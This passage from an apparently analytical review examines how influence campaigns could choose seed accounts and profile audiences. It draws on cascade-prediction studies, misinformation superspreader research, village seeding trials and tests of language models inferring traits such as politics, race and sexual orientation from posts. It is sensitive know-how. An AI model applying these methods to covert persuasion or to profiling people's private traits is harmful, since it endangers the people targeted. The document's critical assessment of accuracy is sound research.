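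The size of these shifts comes from a formula. When a simulated civilian sees a relevant post, the program multiplies seven numbers to get the change in opinion. They include the post's persuasiveness as judged by a language model, the civilian's trust in the source, and an update rate that the researchers set. A higher update rate would have produced larger shifts. Olejnik and colleagues state that the results do not estimate real-world persuasion. The results also do not show whether choosing targets carefully helps, because the researchers compared 1,000 operators with none.

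*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) used a much smaller population, with 10 agents promoting a candidate's hashtag to 40 others. More than 80 percent of the like-minded agents adopted the hashtag within 10 exposures, while opposed agents needed many more. At the Facebook sharing rate, 10 exposures would lead about 2 percent of people to share a link. Adopting a hashtag and sharing a link are different actions, but the gap suggests these agents are far easier to activate than real users.

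Researchers can also build similarity into a simulation. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) reports 4,400 simulations on real Twitter networks of 18 to 42 accounts. When there was a single persuader, it was always the most-followed account, so these runs can't show whether another choice would have worked better. The researchers set the other agents' starting opinions by their network distance from the persuader, so those closest to it already agreed with it most. When two persuaders argued opposite sides, average opinions on each topic ended up close to the answer the language model gave with no persona or feed. A campaign that tested its message this way would partly be measuring the language model's opinions.

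Language models also tend to exaggerate how much people connect with others who share their politics. *LLMs generate structurally realistic social networks but overestimate political homophily* (2024) compared published Twitter data with networks in which a model chose each persona's friends. The generated networks scored 0.52 and 0.64 on a measure of political polarization, depending on the prompting method, while real follow links scored between 0.33 and 0.42.

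More recent evidence is mixed. In *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure*, Tonin, Tizzoni and colleagues (2026) built personas from 100 American survey respondents and used five language models to generate friendships between them. The respondents had reported how many of their friends and family were Democrats or Republicans, on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (all). Three of the models separated the parties too strongly, and the worst was off by more than a point on that scale. The other two mainly gave people, even Republicans, too few Republican contacts.

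The comparison may explain part of the excess separation, because the survey question included relatives, whom people don't choose. The models were also fairly small or from older generations, so newer ones may do better. But such errors can remain even when a simulated network looks realistic overall. Among networks that matched real friendship networks on five structural measures and had nearly the same overall level of political sorting, the same person's simulated contacts could differ by about one point from one network to another.

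The direction of the error matters when choosing seeds. If a simulation separates the parties too strongly, simulated messages will rarely cross between them. A campaign using it would pay for separate seeds on each side and overlook people with friends in both parties, who could have passed the message between them.

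## Tests of whether the chosen people spread more

Benchmarks for choosing seeds measure simulated spread, so they can't show whether the people ranked highest spread real messages further. To test this, some researchers rank accounts using old data and check the ranking against later posts. Others run field experiments. They choose people by different methods in different communities, give them all the same message, and count how many others act on it.

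### Predicting who will spread a link

In *Everyone's an Influencer* (2011), Bakshy, Hofman and colleagues tracked 1.6 million Twitter users for two months in 2009. When a user posted a web link that nobody they followed had posted before, the researchers traced its reposts through the user's followers, those followers' followers, and so on. If a reposter followed several people who had already posted the link, the researchers credited the earliest. Crediting the latest, or splitting the credit, led to the same conclusions.

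This produced 74 million cascades, and the great majority ended immediately. The average cascade contained 1.14 accounts, including the one that started it.

The researchers then used the first month's data to predict each user's average cascade size in the second month. Their model, a regression tree, sorts users into groups with a series of yes-or-no questions and predicts the same value for everyone in a group. The available inputs were followers, accounts followed, number of tweets, date of joining and past reposts. The tree used only two of these, the number of followers and how often direct followers had reposted the user's earlier links. Users in the top group had at least about 1,870 followers and 6.2 such reposts per link, and the model predicted about 8.7 further posts for each of their new links.

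The researchers judged the predictions by R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a model accounts for. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model no better than guessing the overall average. R² was 0.98 for group averages and 0.34 for individual users.

In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) repeated the exercise with much more data. They collected 852 million tweets from February 2015 that linked to 100 popular English-language sites, trained models on the first three weeks and tested them on the last week. Their data also included the topics of users and links, and the past success of both.

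| Information given to the model | R² for the size of a cascade |
|---|---|
| Content and topic of the link | close to 0 |
| The same, plus how well the link had done before | below 0.05 |
| Followers, activity and age of the account | almost 0.2 |
| The same, plus the account's average past retweets | 0.42 |
| Everything, on the 183 million tweets with complete data | 0.48 |

An account's average past retweets predicted how far its posts would spread almost as well as all the information combined. Someone mapping influence could therefore use this simple average instead of a large model and lose little accuracy. The predictions would still be imprecise, because more than half of the variation in spread remained unexplained.

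### Why groups are easier to predict than accounts

Predictions can be excellent for groups and poor for individuals. Suppose a post from a popular account has a 1 percent chance of getting 1,000 reshares and otherwise gets none, while for an ordinary account the chance is 0.1 percent. Popular accounts would then average 10 reshares per post, and ordinary ones would average 1.

Even someone who knows these chances exactly can't predict which posts will take off. With equal numbers of each type of account, R² for single posts is about 0.004, because nearly all the variation comes from luck. But across 10,000 popular accounts, the luck mostly cancels out, and the average will usually fall between 9 and 11.

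So a ranking with a low R² can still be useful. In the example, choosing popular accounts multiplies the expected reshares by ten. But a campaign that approaches one of them will get nothing 99 percent of the time, and it would need to approach about 300 for a 95 percent chance that at least one post spreads widely. Bakshy and colleagues recommend that marketers target many accounts, and compare this to holding an investment portfolio.

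To estimate how accurate predictions for single posts could become with better data, Martin and colleagues simulated billions of cascades on an artificial network of 7 million accounts, using essentially the independent cascade model. When all messages were equally appealing and the predictor was given each message's appeal and starting account, R² reached about 0.93. When appeal varied by just 15 percent around the average, R² fell to 0.60, even though the predictor was still given each message's exact appeal. Errors in estimating appeal lowered R² further.

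The exact ceiling depends on the simulation's assumptions, and R² is sensitive to a few very large cascades. Still, a campaign seems unlikely to know the appeal of an unpublished message to within 15 percent.

Predictions become much more accurate once a post has started to spread. Martin and colleagues call using this early data "peeking" and exclude it, because it doesn't help anyone choose a message or a first account. But the improvement suggests a practical strategy of trying many accounts cheaply, then spending more on the posts that are already doing well.

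### What it costs to reach ordinary accounts

Whether to choose a few prominent accounts or many ordinary ones depends on price. Bakshy and colleagues assumed that a sponsored tweet costs one cent per follower, a rate they took from news reports, plus a fixed cost for finding and recruiting each account:

cost of an account = fixed cost + $0.01 × followers

If accounts cost a cent per follower, adding a fixed cost of $100 per account raises the total to about a dollar per follower for an account with 100 followers and two cents per follower for one with 10,000.

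The researchers combined these prices with their predictions. With no fixed cost for recruiting, the least influential users, with about 14 followers each, produced over 15 times as many reposts per dollar as the most influential. At a fixed cost of $100, users with roughly average influence were the best value. The most influential users became the best value only when the fixed cost reached around $1,000 per account.

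These calculations used observed posts, and nobody was paid to tweet. Links that users choose themselves may spread differently from links a marketer gives them. The predicted reposts also include some by people who would have posted the link anyway. If the general argument holds, though, software that makes it cheap to find and contact thousands of small accounts weakens the case for targeting a short list of key spreaders.

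### A receptive public

Duncan Watts, who worked on both Twitter studies, had already questioned the importance of special individuals in *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation* (Watts and Dodds, 2007), which simulated how ideas spread between people who influence one another. Under most of the conditions tested, large cascades depended on a critical mass of easily influenced people. Dodds compares the process to a forest fire, whose size depends more on the forest than on the spark. According to Science News' *The Power of Being Influenced*, influential people's ideas did spread much further than other people's in a few of the simulated networks, but those networks were unlikely to resemble real ones.

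Simple arithmetic shows why the audience can matter so much. Suppose a well-connected person convinces 8 people directly and an average person convinces 2. If everyone they convince goes on to convince half a person on average, the totals are

8 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 16 and 2 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 4

If the public is more receptive and each convinced person convinces 0.9 others, the totals become 80 and 20. An average person with a receptive public therefore spreads the idea further than a well-connected person with an indifferent one. If each convinced person convinces more than one other on average, the idea can keep spreading until it runs out of people, and who started it matters much less.

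Twitter links seem to be far below that point. Simulations by Martin and colleagues matched the real average cascade size when each account passed a message to 0.2 or 0.3 others. At that rate, later steps add only about 25 to 45 percent to the people reached directly, so the size of the first audience matters a lot. Watts and Dodds's argument therefore applies better to ideas that keep spreading on their own, such as a fashion or a protest movement, than to a typical post. They also present their results as a reason to test more carefully whether influential people matter, without ruling out that such people do.

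### A few accounts that spread most false news

In some areas the same accounts repeatedly spread the most, which would be unlikely if luck decided so much. DeVerna, Aiyappa and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and characterizing superspreaders of low-credibility content on Twitter*, tested whether past behavior predicts which accounts will spread links to unreliable sites. They took a 10 percent sample of all tweets from January to October 2020 and kept the 2.4 million that linked to any of 738 sites on a list from professional fact-checkers.

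The researchers ranked the 47,012 accounts that had posted unreliable links in January and February. They then measured what share of the retweets in the next eight months went to the top accounts in each ranking. One ranking used an h-index borrowed from the evaluation of scientists, not the network score of the same name. An account has an h-index of at least 20 if it has written 20 posts with unreliable links that each got at least 20 retweets.

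The top 10 accounts by h-index received 34.6 percent of all later retweets of unreliable links, and the top 10 by total past retweets received 34.3 percent. A perfect ranking, made in hindsight, would have reached 38.1 percent, so a more complicated method could have gained at most 3.5 percentage points over the h-index. The 10 accounts with the most followers received almost none of the retweets. Ranking accounts by how likely they were to be bots did worst overall.

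This result is consistent with the poor predictions for single cascades. Each account's total covers eight months and, for a frequent poster, many posts, so luck averages out as it does across a group of accounts. The test is also easier, because a few accounts can reliably rank at the top even when the exact size of their next cascade can't be predicted.

Three things limit what a campaign can conclude. The retweet counts use naive attribution, so the list leaves out people who mainly pass on others' posts. The researchers also assume that removing an account would eliminate every retweet of its posts, although other accounts might have posted the same links. Finally, the top accounts, which included the official accounts of both major American parties and that of Donald Trump Jr., already had their own messages and would not necessarily pass on a campaign's.

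In *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024) matched US voter records to Twitter accounts by name and location to build a panel of 664,391 voters who were active during the 2020 election. Of these, 2,107 people (0.3 percent) posted 80 percent of the panel's links to fake news sites. Sharing of other political news was also concentrated, but less so, with 11,199 people posting 80 percent of the links.

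About 5.2 percent of the panel followed at least one of these "supersharers", who supplied almost a quarter of the fake news available to their average follower. For 11 percent of their followers, they were the only source of it. Their average age was 58, 59 percent were women and 64 percent were registered Republicans. The researchers found little sign of automation, with at most about 7 percent likely to be bots.

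Three quarters of the average supersharer's tweets were retweets, so a ranking that uses naive attribution would miss much of what supersharers do. The 80 percent figure measures how much they posted, and doesn't show that they caused 80 percent of what people saw or believed. The researchers also identified supersharers using data from the same months that the figure covers, so it is not a test of prediction like the one by DeVerna and colleagues.

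Concentration also occurs outside false content. *One Year of COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation on Twitter* reports that verified accounts were about 15 percent of those posting about vaccines and were responsible for about 43 percent of the content. Among accounts whose vaccine posts linked to unreliable sites, verified accounts were less than 6 percent and got about 34 percent of the retweets.

### The "Disinformation Dozen"

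The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2021), a campaign group, made the best-known claim about concentration when it told Congress that 12 opponents of vaccination produced 65 percent of anti-vaccine content. Its figure for Facebook alone was 73 percent. Facebook replied that the 12 accounted for about 0.05 percent of views of vaccine-related content. The two claims could both be correct, because the group measured how much anti-vaccine content the 12 produced, while Facebook measured their share of views of any vaccine-related content.

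| | Campaign group | Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| What it counted | Posts and shares | Views |
| Credited to the 12 | Links featuring them or coming from their websites, whoever posted them | Their own posts, plus links associated with them |
| Out of | All posts and shares of 483 anti-vaccine links found in 30 Facebook groups | All vaccine-related content on Facebook, true or false |
| Result | 73% | about 0.05% |

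The choice of denominator alone could explain most of the gap. If anti-vaccine posts drew 1 percent of all views of vaccine content, 0.05 percent of the total would be 5 percent of anti-vaccine views. If they drew 0.1 percent, it would be 50 percent. Facebook didn't publish that share, so its figure can't show how dominant the 12 were among opponents of vaccination.

The campaign group's sample had serious problems too. Writing for Facebook in *How We’re Taking Action Against Vaccine Misinformation Superspreaders*, Bickert (2021) objected that the campaign had not explained how it chose the 30 anti-vaccine groups or why they would be representative. The objection is strong because a different set of groups might have favored other authors. Facebook had also removed more than three dozen pages, groups and accounts linked to the 12 and made other posts less visible, which may have lowered Facebook's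 own figure.

Ahmed (2021) replied for the campaign group in *Fact-Checking Facebook’s Latest Disinformation Campaign* that it had never claimed to describe all discussion of vaccines, and that Facebook's count missed copies of the 12 people's material posted by others. But the group's website says that the 12 are responsible for almost two-thirds of the anti-vaccine content on social media, which is a much broader claim than one about 483 links.

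The 65 percent is also an average of two very different results. On Twitter, the group searched for anti-vaccine words and known activists, and only 17 percent of the tweets it found featured the 12. On Facebook, the figure was 73 percent. The average is close to Facebook's figure because the sample contained 689,404 Facebook posts and shares but only 123,494 tweets. The result varied with the platform and how the group collected the posts, even though the 12 people, the six weeks and the researchers were the same.

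### Field experiments with chosen seeds

Field experiments change who receives a message, which none of the online studies did. Three teams compared seeds chosen with some knowledge of the network against seeds chosen at random. Kim, Hwong and colleagues (2015), in *Social network targeting to maximise population behaviour change*, and Edoardo Airoldi and Nicholas Christakis (2024) worked in Honduras, while Abhijit Banerjee and three coworkers (2019) worked in India. Two other teams tested network methods against alternatives other than random selection. Lori Beaman and three coworkers (2021) worked with farmers in Malawi, and Wilder, Onasch-Vera and colleagues (2020), in *Clinical trial of an AI-augmented intervention for HIV prevention*, worked with homeless young people in an American city.

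| Trial | How the network method chose seeds | Comparison | Outcome | Did it beat random choice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, 32 villages | Friends named by random villagers, or the villagers named most often | Random villagers | Use of multivitamins and of chlorine to purify water | Named friends did for vitamins, by 12%, but not for chlorine. The most-named villagers did for neither |
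| Banerjee and coworkers, 213 villages | People whom villagers called good at spreading news | Random villagers, or villagers of high status | Phone calls to enter a free prize draw | Yes |
| Banerjee and coworkers, 517 villages | The same | Random villagers | Childhood vaccinations | Yes, by 22% |
| Airoldi and Christakis, 176 villages | Friends named by random villagers | Random households | 117 measures of health knowledge, attitudes and practices | Yes, it took fewer households to reach a given level of uptake |
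| Beaman and coworkers, 200 villages | Farmers picked by models of spread | Farmers chosen by a government adviser or by where they lived | Use of a new planting method | Not tested |
| Wilder and colleagues, 3 drop-in centers | An algorithm | The best-connected youths, or no program | Sex without a condom | Not tested |

Choosing friends works because popular people appear on many other people's lists of friends. Suppose one person in a group of ten is friends with the other nine, who have no other friends. Picking someone at random finds the popular person 10 percent of the time, while asking a randomly picked person to name a friend finds the popular person 90 percent of the time. Kim and colleagues point out that this method doesn't require a map of the network, which makes it practical for a health agency.

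Popularity can't fully explain the result, however, because the villagers named most often did no better than random ones. In the World Economic Forum's *How to use social networks to improve public health* (2015), Christakis suggests that the best-connected people are often friends with one another, so their message stays within one part of the village. The same overlap makes simple position scores a poor way to pick several seeds. Random villagers are scattered across the network, so asking them to name a friend spreads the seeds out.

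Banerjee and his coworkers asked villagers more directly who would be good at spreading news. Villagers can answer from experience without knowing who is friends with whom, and their answers can reflect qualities that no position score includes, such as enjoying a chat. The vaccination result is the most persuasive of these findings because the trial was large and measured clinic visits rather than opinions.

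The later Honduran trial used a 22-month health education program and varied the share of households that received it. *Exploiting social influence to magnify population-level behaviour change* (Shakya, Stafford and colleagues, 2017) set out the design in advance. Knowledge spread to other households more readily than behavior did. This only loosely matches the difference between vitamins and chlorine in the first trial, but both results suggest that the value of good seeds depends on what they spread.

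In Malawi the new method was pit planting, in which farmers plant maize in shallow pits that hold water. Beaman's team trained two farmers in each village. Adoption was higher in villages where network models had picked the two farmers than in villages where the government adviser had. The researchers concluded that many farmers needed to hear from more than one person who knew the method, as in the complex contagions that Centola and Macy described. The experiment had no group of randomly chosen farmers, so it could not test whether network models do better than random choice.

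### An algorithm for choosing peer leaders

Of these experiments, the trial by Wilder and colleagues comes closest to testing the algorithms that computer scientists study. It enrolled 713 young people and trained about 15 percent of those in each program group to talk to others about condoms and HIV tests. The algorithm, CHANGE, had to solve problems that benchmarks leave out.

Nobody had a map of the participants' friendships, so social workers asked about a fifth of them to name their contacts. They chose half of this group at random and the other half from the friends whom the first half named. About half of the young people invited to become peer leaders were expected not to turn up, so CHANGE chose leaders in several rounds, taking into account who had already attended.

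The researchers also didn't know how likely a message was to pass from one person to another. CHANGE looks for seeds that do reasonably well whatever that probability is, by solving

max over S of min over p of f(S, p) / OPT(p)

Here S is a set of seeds, p is the passing probability, f is the expected number of people informed, and OPT(p) is the best result possible at that probability. In the earlier comparison, account A has 10 followers, and account B has 6 followers with 10 followers each. At a passing probability of 0.01, B reaches about two thirds as many people as A. At 0.20, A reaches only 56 percent as many as B. Across that range, B's worst result as a share of the best possible is higher than A's, so a cautious planner would choose B.

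After the program, young people in the CHANGE groups had 31 percent lower odds of recent anal sex without a condom than those who got no program. In the groups led by the best-connected youths, the odds were 20 percent lower, but that difference was not statistically significant. The odds of vaginal sex without a condom were 22 percent lower in the CHANGE groups and 12 percent lower in the groups led by the best-connected youths, but neither difference met the usual standard of significance.

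The data don't establish that CHANGE was substantially more effective than choosing the best-connected youths, although Wilder and colleagues conclude that it was. A significant result for one method and a non-significant result for the other don't show that the two differ, and their ranges of uncertainty overlap almost completely. The 95 percent interval for the odds ratio for anal sex was 0.49 to 0.98 with CHANGE and 0.55 to 1.17 with the best-connected youths.

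The trial had only nine groups, with each method used once at each center, so a lively or difficult group could have affected the result. The outcomes were self-reported, and 42 percent of participants missed the three-month survey. No group had randomly chosen leaders, so the trial can't show whether a program with no network information would have worked as well. Still, CHANGE got at least comparable results from interviews with a fifth of the participants, while the rival method used a survey of the whole network. The reduction in interviewing may be the most useful result for an agency with few staff.

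### Reusing old experiments

Many seeding trials are too small to distinguish a modest improvement from chance. Alex Chin, Dean Eckles and Johan Ugander developed a method that gets more information from these trials by using the fact that a random draw sometimes picks the same people a network method would have picked.

Suppose an experiment chose one seed at random in each of many villages like the group of ten with one popular person. The popular person was the seed in about a tenth of the villages. Asking someone to name a friend would have picked that person in nine tenths of them, so the analyst gives those villages a weight of 0.9/0.1, or 9. Villages with any other seed get a weight of 1/9. The weighted average of the outcomes estimates what would have happened if the experimenters had chosen seeds by asking for friends.

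Chin and his coworkers applied this to two earlier experiments, one that marketed insurance to households and one that tried to reduce bullying in schools. Wilder and colleagues report that Chin's team concluded that choosing named friends did not measurably improve the results. Even the improved estimates had considerable uncertainty, so this doesn't show that there was no benefit. But this finding and the chlorine result together make it hard to argue that named friends are better seeds for every purpose.

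### Adding a few more random seeds

A network method that works must also justify the cost of mapping the network. Mohammad Akbarpour, Suraj Malladi and Amin Saberi proved that, in some widely used models, a message first given to randomly chosen people spreads at least as far as one given to the best possible set of slightly fewer people. Where this holds, an organization could skip the mapping and spend the money on giving the message to a few more people at the start.

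Tossing the coins for all the links in advance, as in the proof for greedy selection, shows why. If messages pass easily enough, the links that transmit join a large share of the population into one big cluster, and everyone else is in tiny groups. Any seed in the big cluster reaches all of it, so a second seed there adds nothing.

If the big cluster contains 4,000 of a town's 10,000 people, a perfectly chosen seed reaches about 4,000 people, while a random seed has a 40 percent chance of being in the cluster.

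| Random seeds | Chance that at least one is in the cluster | Expected reach within the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 1,600 |
| 3 | 78% | 3,136 |
| 5 | 92% | 3,689 |
| 10 | 99% | 3,976 |

Ten random people therefore do almost as well as one perfect choice, and they don't depend on an accurate map.

The argument fails when no big cluster forms. If each person passes a message to fewer than one other on average, it soon dies out wherever it starts, and most of the reach comes from the seeds' own contacts. This seems to be usual for links on Twitter. The users in Bakshy and colleagues' network data had 557 followers on average, with a median of 85 and a maximum of almost 4 million. Matching the direct audience of one account with a million followers would take far more than a few extra seeds: about 1,800 accounts of average size, even if none of their followers overlapped.

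Random seeds also do badly when people need to hear from several others before they act. Two random farmers in a large village will rarely share any contacts, so few of their neighbors will hear about pit planting twice. A short deadline is also a problem, because a message from a random seed may need many steps to reach the center of the network. Making up for random selection by adding seeds is practical only if extra seeds are cheap. A campaign can easily send ten more leaflets, but training ten more peer leaders for half a day each is much harder.

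### From villages to platforms

The village trials give the clearest evidence that some people are better seeds than others, but a social media campaign may not see the same gains. The largest difference is that audience sizes vary much more online. A popular account can have thousands of times as many followers as an ordinary one, while a popular villager may have several times as many contacts as a neighbor. Good targeting should therefore matter more online, at least for reaching people directly. But popular accounts are also easier to identify and more expensive to use, because follower counts are public and large accounts charge for access.

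Asking people for names doesn't transfer easily to social media either. A program could imitate this by taking random users and picking an account that each one follows, but it would mostly find celebrities and news organizations, which are well connected but probably uninterested. Villagers in India named people they knew, who could be approached and might agree to help.

Online links are also a poor substitute for personal ones. Wilder and colleagues had planned to map friendships at the drop-in centers through Facebook, but in pilot studies they found that some of the young people didn't use it, and that many who did weren't Facebook friends with the people they spent time with. The seeds in that trial also received payment, four hours of training and weekly support, which a sponsored post doesn't provide. In a commentary on the first Honduran trial, Elwert (2015), in *Public health*,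 argues that research on passing on practical health skills needs real offline settings, because such skills take hands-on training.

Recent experiments with political content creators come closer to what online campaigns do, but they don't test whether the chosen creators spread a message further than others would. John Marshall and coworkers, for example, randomly encouraged young American adults to follow progressive creators for several months in 2024, which can show whether the creators changed their followers' views. To test an influence map, researchers would have to randomize how the creators are chosen. They could give the same message to highly ranked accounts in some communities and to randomly chosen accounts in others, then measure how far it spread beyond each account's own followers.

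## Inferring the traits and opinions of an audience

After choosing key spreaders, someone mapping an influence network sorts everyone else into audience segments. They can group accounts by their links to one another, or infer people's traits and opinions from what they write. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) call these approaches graph-based and text-based in *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*.

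### Grouping by links or by words

A program can group accounts by their links alone, as it did with reshares in the bus example. The grouping doesn't show what the members have in common, so someone has to read some posts before labeling the two groups "against the cut" and "for the cut". Because of homophily, the label is a reasonable guess even for members who have never written about buses. But it assigns the same opinion to everyone in a group, including a reporter who follows both sides, and the groups can change from one run of the algorithm to the next.

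With the text-based approach, software labels each person from their posts. The output for Carla might look like this:

| Label | Value | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Ana's town | 95% |
| Age | 45 to 64 | 60% |
| Politics | Right of center | 55% |
| Stance on the bus cut | In favor | 98% |

Carla posted an article in favor of the cut, so the last label has direct evidence behind it. The software guessed her age and politics from hints.

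A program can also use both kinds of evidence. Alizadeh and colleagues created dummy accounts on X and asked language models to describe their owners. The models tended to guess gender and age better when an account followed others, but only 27 accounts avoided suspension, so the difference could be due to chance.

### From Facebook Likes to Reddit comments

*Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) made automated profiling widely known. The study used Facebook Likes, profile details and questionnaire answers from 58,466 American volunteers. Software compressed each person's Likes into at most 100 numbers, and a statistical model learned to predict traits from them.

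For traits with two values, the researchers reported the AUC, which is the chance that the model correctly ranks two people, one from each group. Guessing would score 50 percent. The model scored 93 percent for gender and 85 percent for telling Democrats from Republicans, but only 60 percent for whether someone's parents had separated.

For traits measured on a scale, the correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.75 for age, 0.43 for openness to experience and 0.17 for satisfaction with life. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation the model explains, which is only 18 percent for openness. Later results were similar. *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) reported a correlation of 0.43 for income, and a review of personality studies cited in *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for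 diagnosing personal traits* found average correlations between 0.29 and 0.40.

Few Likes revealed a trait directly. Fewer than 5 percent of the users labeled gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so the model relied on weak clues such as liking Britney Spears.

The Likes model needed training data from thousands of people whose traits the researchers already knew. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, showed that language models could infer traits without such data. They gave GPT-4 the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked it to guess eight traits. In one illustration, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn", and the model infers that the commuter lives in Melbourne, where drivers use that maneuver. GPT-4 got 85.5 percent of the labels right, at about a hundredth of the cost of human readers. After commercial software deleted place names and other identifying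 details, GPT-4 still got 55 percent of locations right, down from 86 percent.

### Accuracy by trait

Results are less impressive when guesses are checked against survey answers. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026) used posts by 1,000 X users who had reported their own traits to a polling company. The study gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 one post at a time. The table compares its results with those of the two older studies, which used different measures and people.

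| Trait | Facebook Likes: pairs told apart | Reddit comments: GPT-4's correct labels | One post on X: Claude's correct labels | Always guessing the most common answer on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 93% | 98% | 69% | 54% |
| Race | 95% (Black and white Americans) | not tested | 79% | 79% |
| Politics | 85% (Democrats and Republicans) | not tested | 35% (five ideological groups) | 31% |
| Relationship status | 65–73% | 92% | no better than guessing | 60% |
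| Age | measured by correlation | 78% | no better than guessing | 26% |
| Education | not tested | 68% | no better than guessing | 37% |
| Income | not tested | 63% | no better than guessing | 30% |
| Location | not tested | 86% | not tested | not tested |

Claude identified users' race correctly 79 percent of the time, but 79 percent of the users were white, so labeling everyone white would have been equally accurate. Claude correctly labeled 96 percent of white users, 22 percent of Hispanic users and 17 percent of Black users. A campaign that used these labels to find Black voters would miss most of them.

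That test was hard because it used single posts, which average 92 characters. Models do better with more text. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o whether users of Reddit and a debating site were Republicans or Democrats. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of a group's members that a model finds with the share of its labels that are right. Guessing would score about 0.5. On Reddit, the model scored 0.62 when it judged a user's comments in one forum at a time. Combining its most confident guesses across forums raised this to 0.80, even without forums about politics. Discussions of religion, economics and health revealed more about users' politics than discussions of sports or music.

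Alizadeh and colleagues tested models on 1,384 surveyed X users, giving them only a username and access to the web. The models were most accurate on gender and least accurate on politics. In *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025), which used invented profiles, adding images to text raised the average score for sex from 18.5 to 92.9 out of 100. The text-only score is far below what random guessing would achieve, so the models presumably often gave no answer.

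Measured accuracy at inferring location depends on how precise a guess must be to count as correct. *What Your Posts Reveal* (2026) criticizes earlier tests for not separating coarse guesses from precise ones. Knowing someone's country may be enough to choose the language of an advertisement, but identifying their street could put them in danger.

### Test subjects who reveal more than most people

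Staab and colleagues collected comments from 381 Reddit forums where they expected users to reveal personal details, then read the comments themselves to determine the correct labels. With 520 users and eight traits, there were 4,160 possible labels, but the researchers were confident enough to score only 1,066. GPT-4's 85.5 percent accuracy therefore covers only about a quarter of the possible labels, the ones a careful human reader could identify. If GPT-4 guessed half of the others correctly, its overall accuracy would be about 59 percent.

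The test of political alignment had a similar problem, which Lee and colleagues acknowledge. It included only users who had stated their party or won approval in a strongly partisan forum, and the model had to assign each one to one of two parties. In Pagan and colleagues' panel, 34 percent of people identified with neither. A model that labels 80 percent of partisans correctly and assigns a party to everyone else would be right about only 53 percent of that panel (0.80 × 0.66).

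### Rare groups and false labels

When a group is small, even a good classifier can produce mostly false labels. Its precision, the share of its labels that are right, is

precision = b·s / (b·s + (1−b)·f)

where b is the group's share of the population, s is the share of the group that the software finds, and f is the share of everyone else that it labels by mistake.

In the Facebook data, 4.3 percent of the men were gay, judging by whom their profiles said they were interested in. The model told gay and straight men apart in 88 percent of pairs. If its scores for each group follow bell curves of equal width, one possible cutoff finds about 80 percent of the gay men and mislabels about 20 percent of the straight men. Among 10,000 men, this gives:

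| | Gay men | Straight men |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 430 | 9,570 |
| Labeled gay | 344 | 1,914 |
| Labeled straight | 86 | 7,656 |

The software labels 2,258 men gay, and about 85 percent of these labels are wrong. With a stricter cutoff that mislabels only 1 percent of straight men, almost half of the men labeled gay would still be straight, and the software would miss three quarters of the gay men. For a trait that half the population has, 80 percent of the labels would be right at the original error rates.

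### Stated confidence

Someone mapping a network could try to filter out wrong labels by keeping only those with high confidence. This works if the confidence is well calibrated, meaning that labels with 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models are overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones.

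In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, Wang, Deng and Yang (2026) tested eight language models on 14 qualities of text, such as politeness and emotion. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy ranged from 34 to 54 percentage points. GPT-5-mini's rankings of the texts came closest to those of human readers, but its gap was 47 points.

Keeping only high-confidence labels can make an analysis worse. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5-nano to label sentences from US central bank minutes, then estimated how strongly the bank's stance followed inflation. Using all the model's labels gave an estimate that was 56 percent of the one from human labels, and using only those above 90 percent confidence lowered it to 31 percent.

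A model's confidence can still help rank its guesses. GPT-4o's guesses about political alignment were close to chance at its lowest confidence level and scored above 0.8 at its highest. But this pattern doesn't always hold. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Brianne Lee, 2026) tested six models on matching three short exam answers to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. For five of the six, higher confidence did not go with more correct answers. Claude Fable 5 was right 94 percent of the time with an average confidence of 67 percent, while DeepSeek V4 was right 23 percent of the time with a confidence of 88 percent.

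Lee used just three texts and chose them because they were misleading (the teenager wrote the most formal answer), so the results can't show how often such errors occur. A newer model's success may depend on how the question is asked. Without a list of ages to choose from, Claude Fable 5 placed the teenager within three years of the right age, or gave a range that included it, only 26 percent of the time.

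Someone mapping a network can correct confidence scores using examples with known answers. Wang and colleagues used this method to reduce some gaps between confidence and accuracy from more than 40 points to less than 3. But the most effective corrections often gave nearly every label the same confidence, so the scores were accurate on average but no longer showed which labels to trust.

### Other languages and dialects

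Most of these tests used English, and much of the text came from Americans. Lee and colleagues warn that political parties, and the words that reveal support for them, differ between countries. The surveillance vendor that Anthropic described was labeling people in Iran and the Persian Gulf, so accuracy on American Reddit users is weak evidence of how accurate its labels were.

A model is likely to make more errors on subjects that appear less often in its training text. It can connect a hook turn with Melbourne because people have written about Melbourne's traffic in English, but it may have no data on driving habits in a small Iranian town. Writing style can also mislead a model. Several of the models that Brianne Lee tested mistook formal writing for a sign of age. A model could similarly mistake regional spelling or a second-language speaker's grammar for a sign of youth or little education.

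The size of these errors is uncertain, and further training may reduce them. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026), a study of predicting Likes in Luxembourgish, cautions against judging language models only by how they perform without such training.

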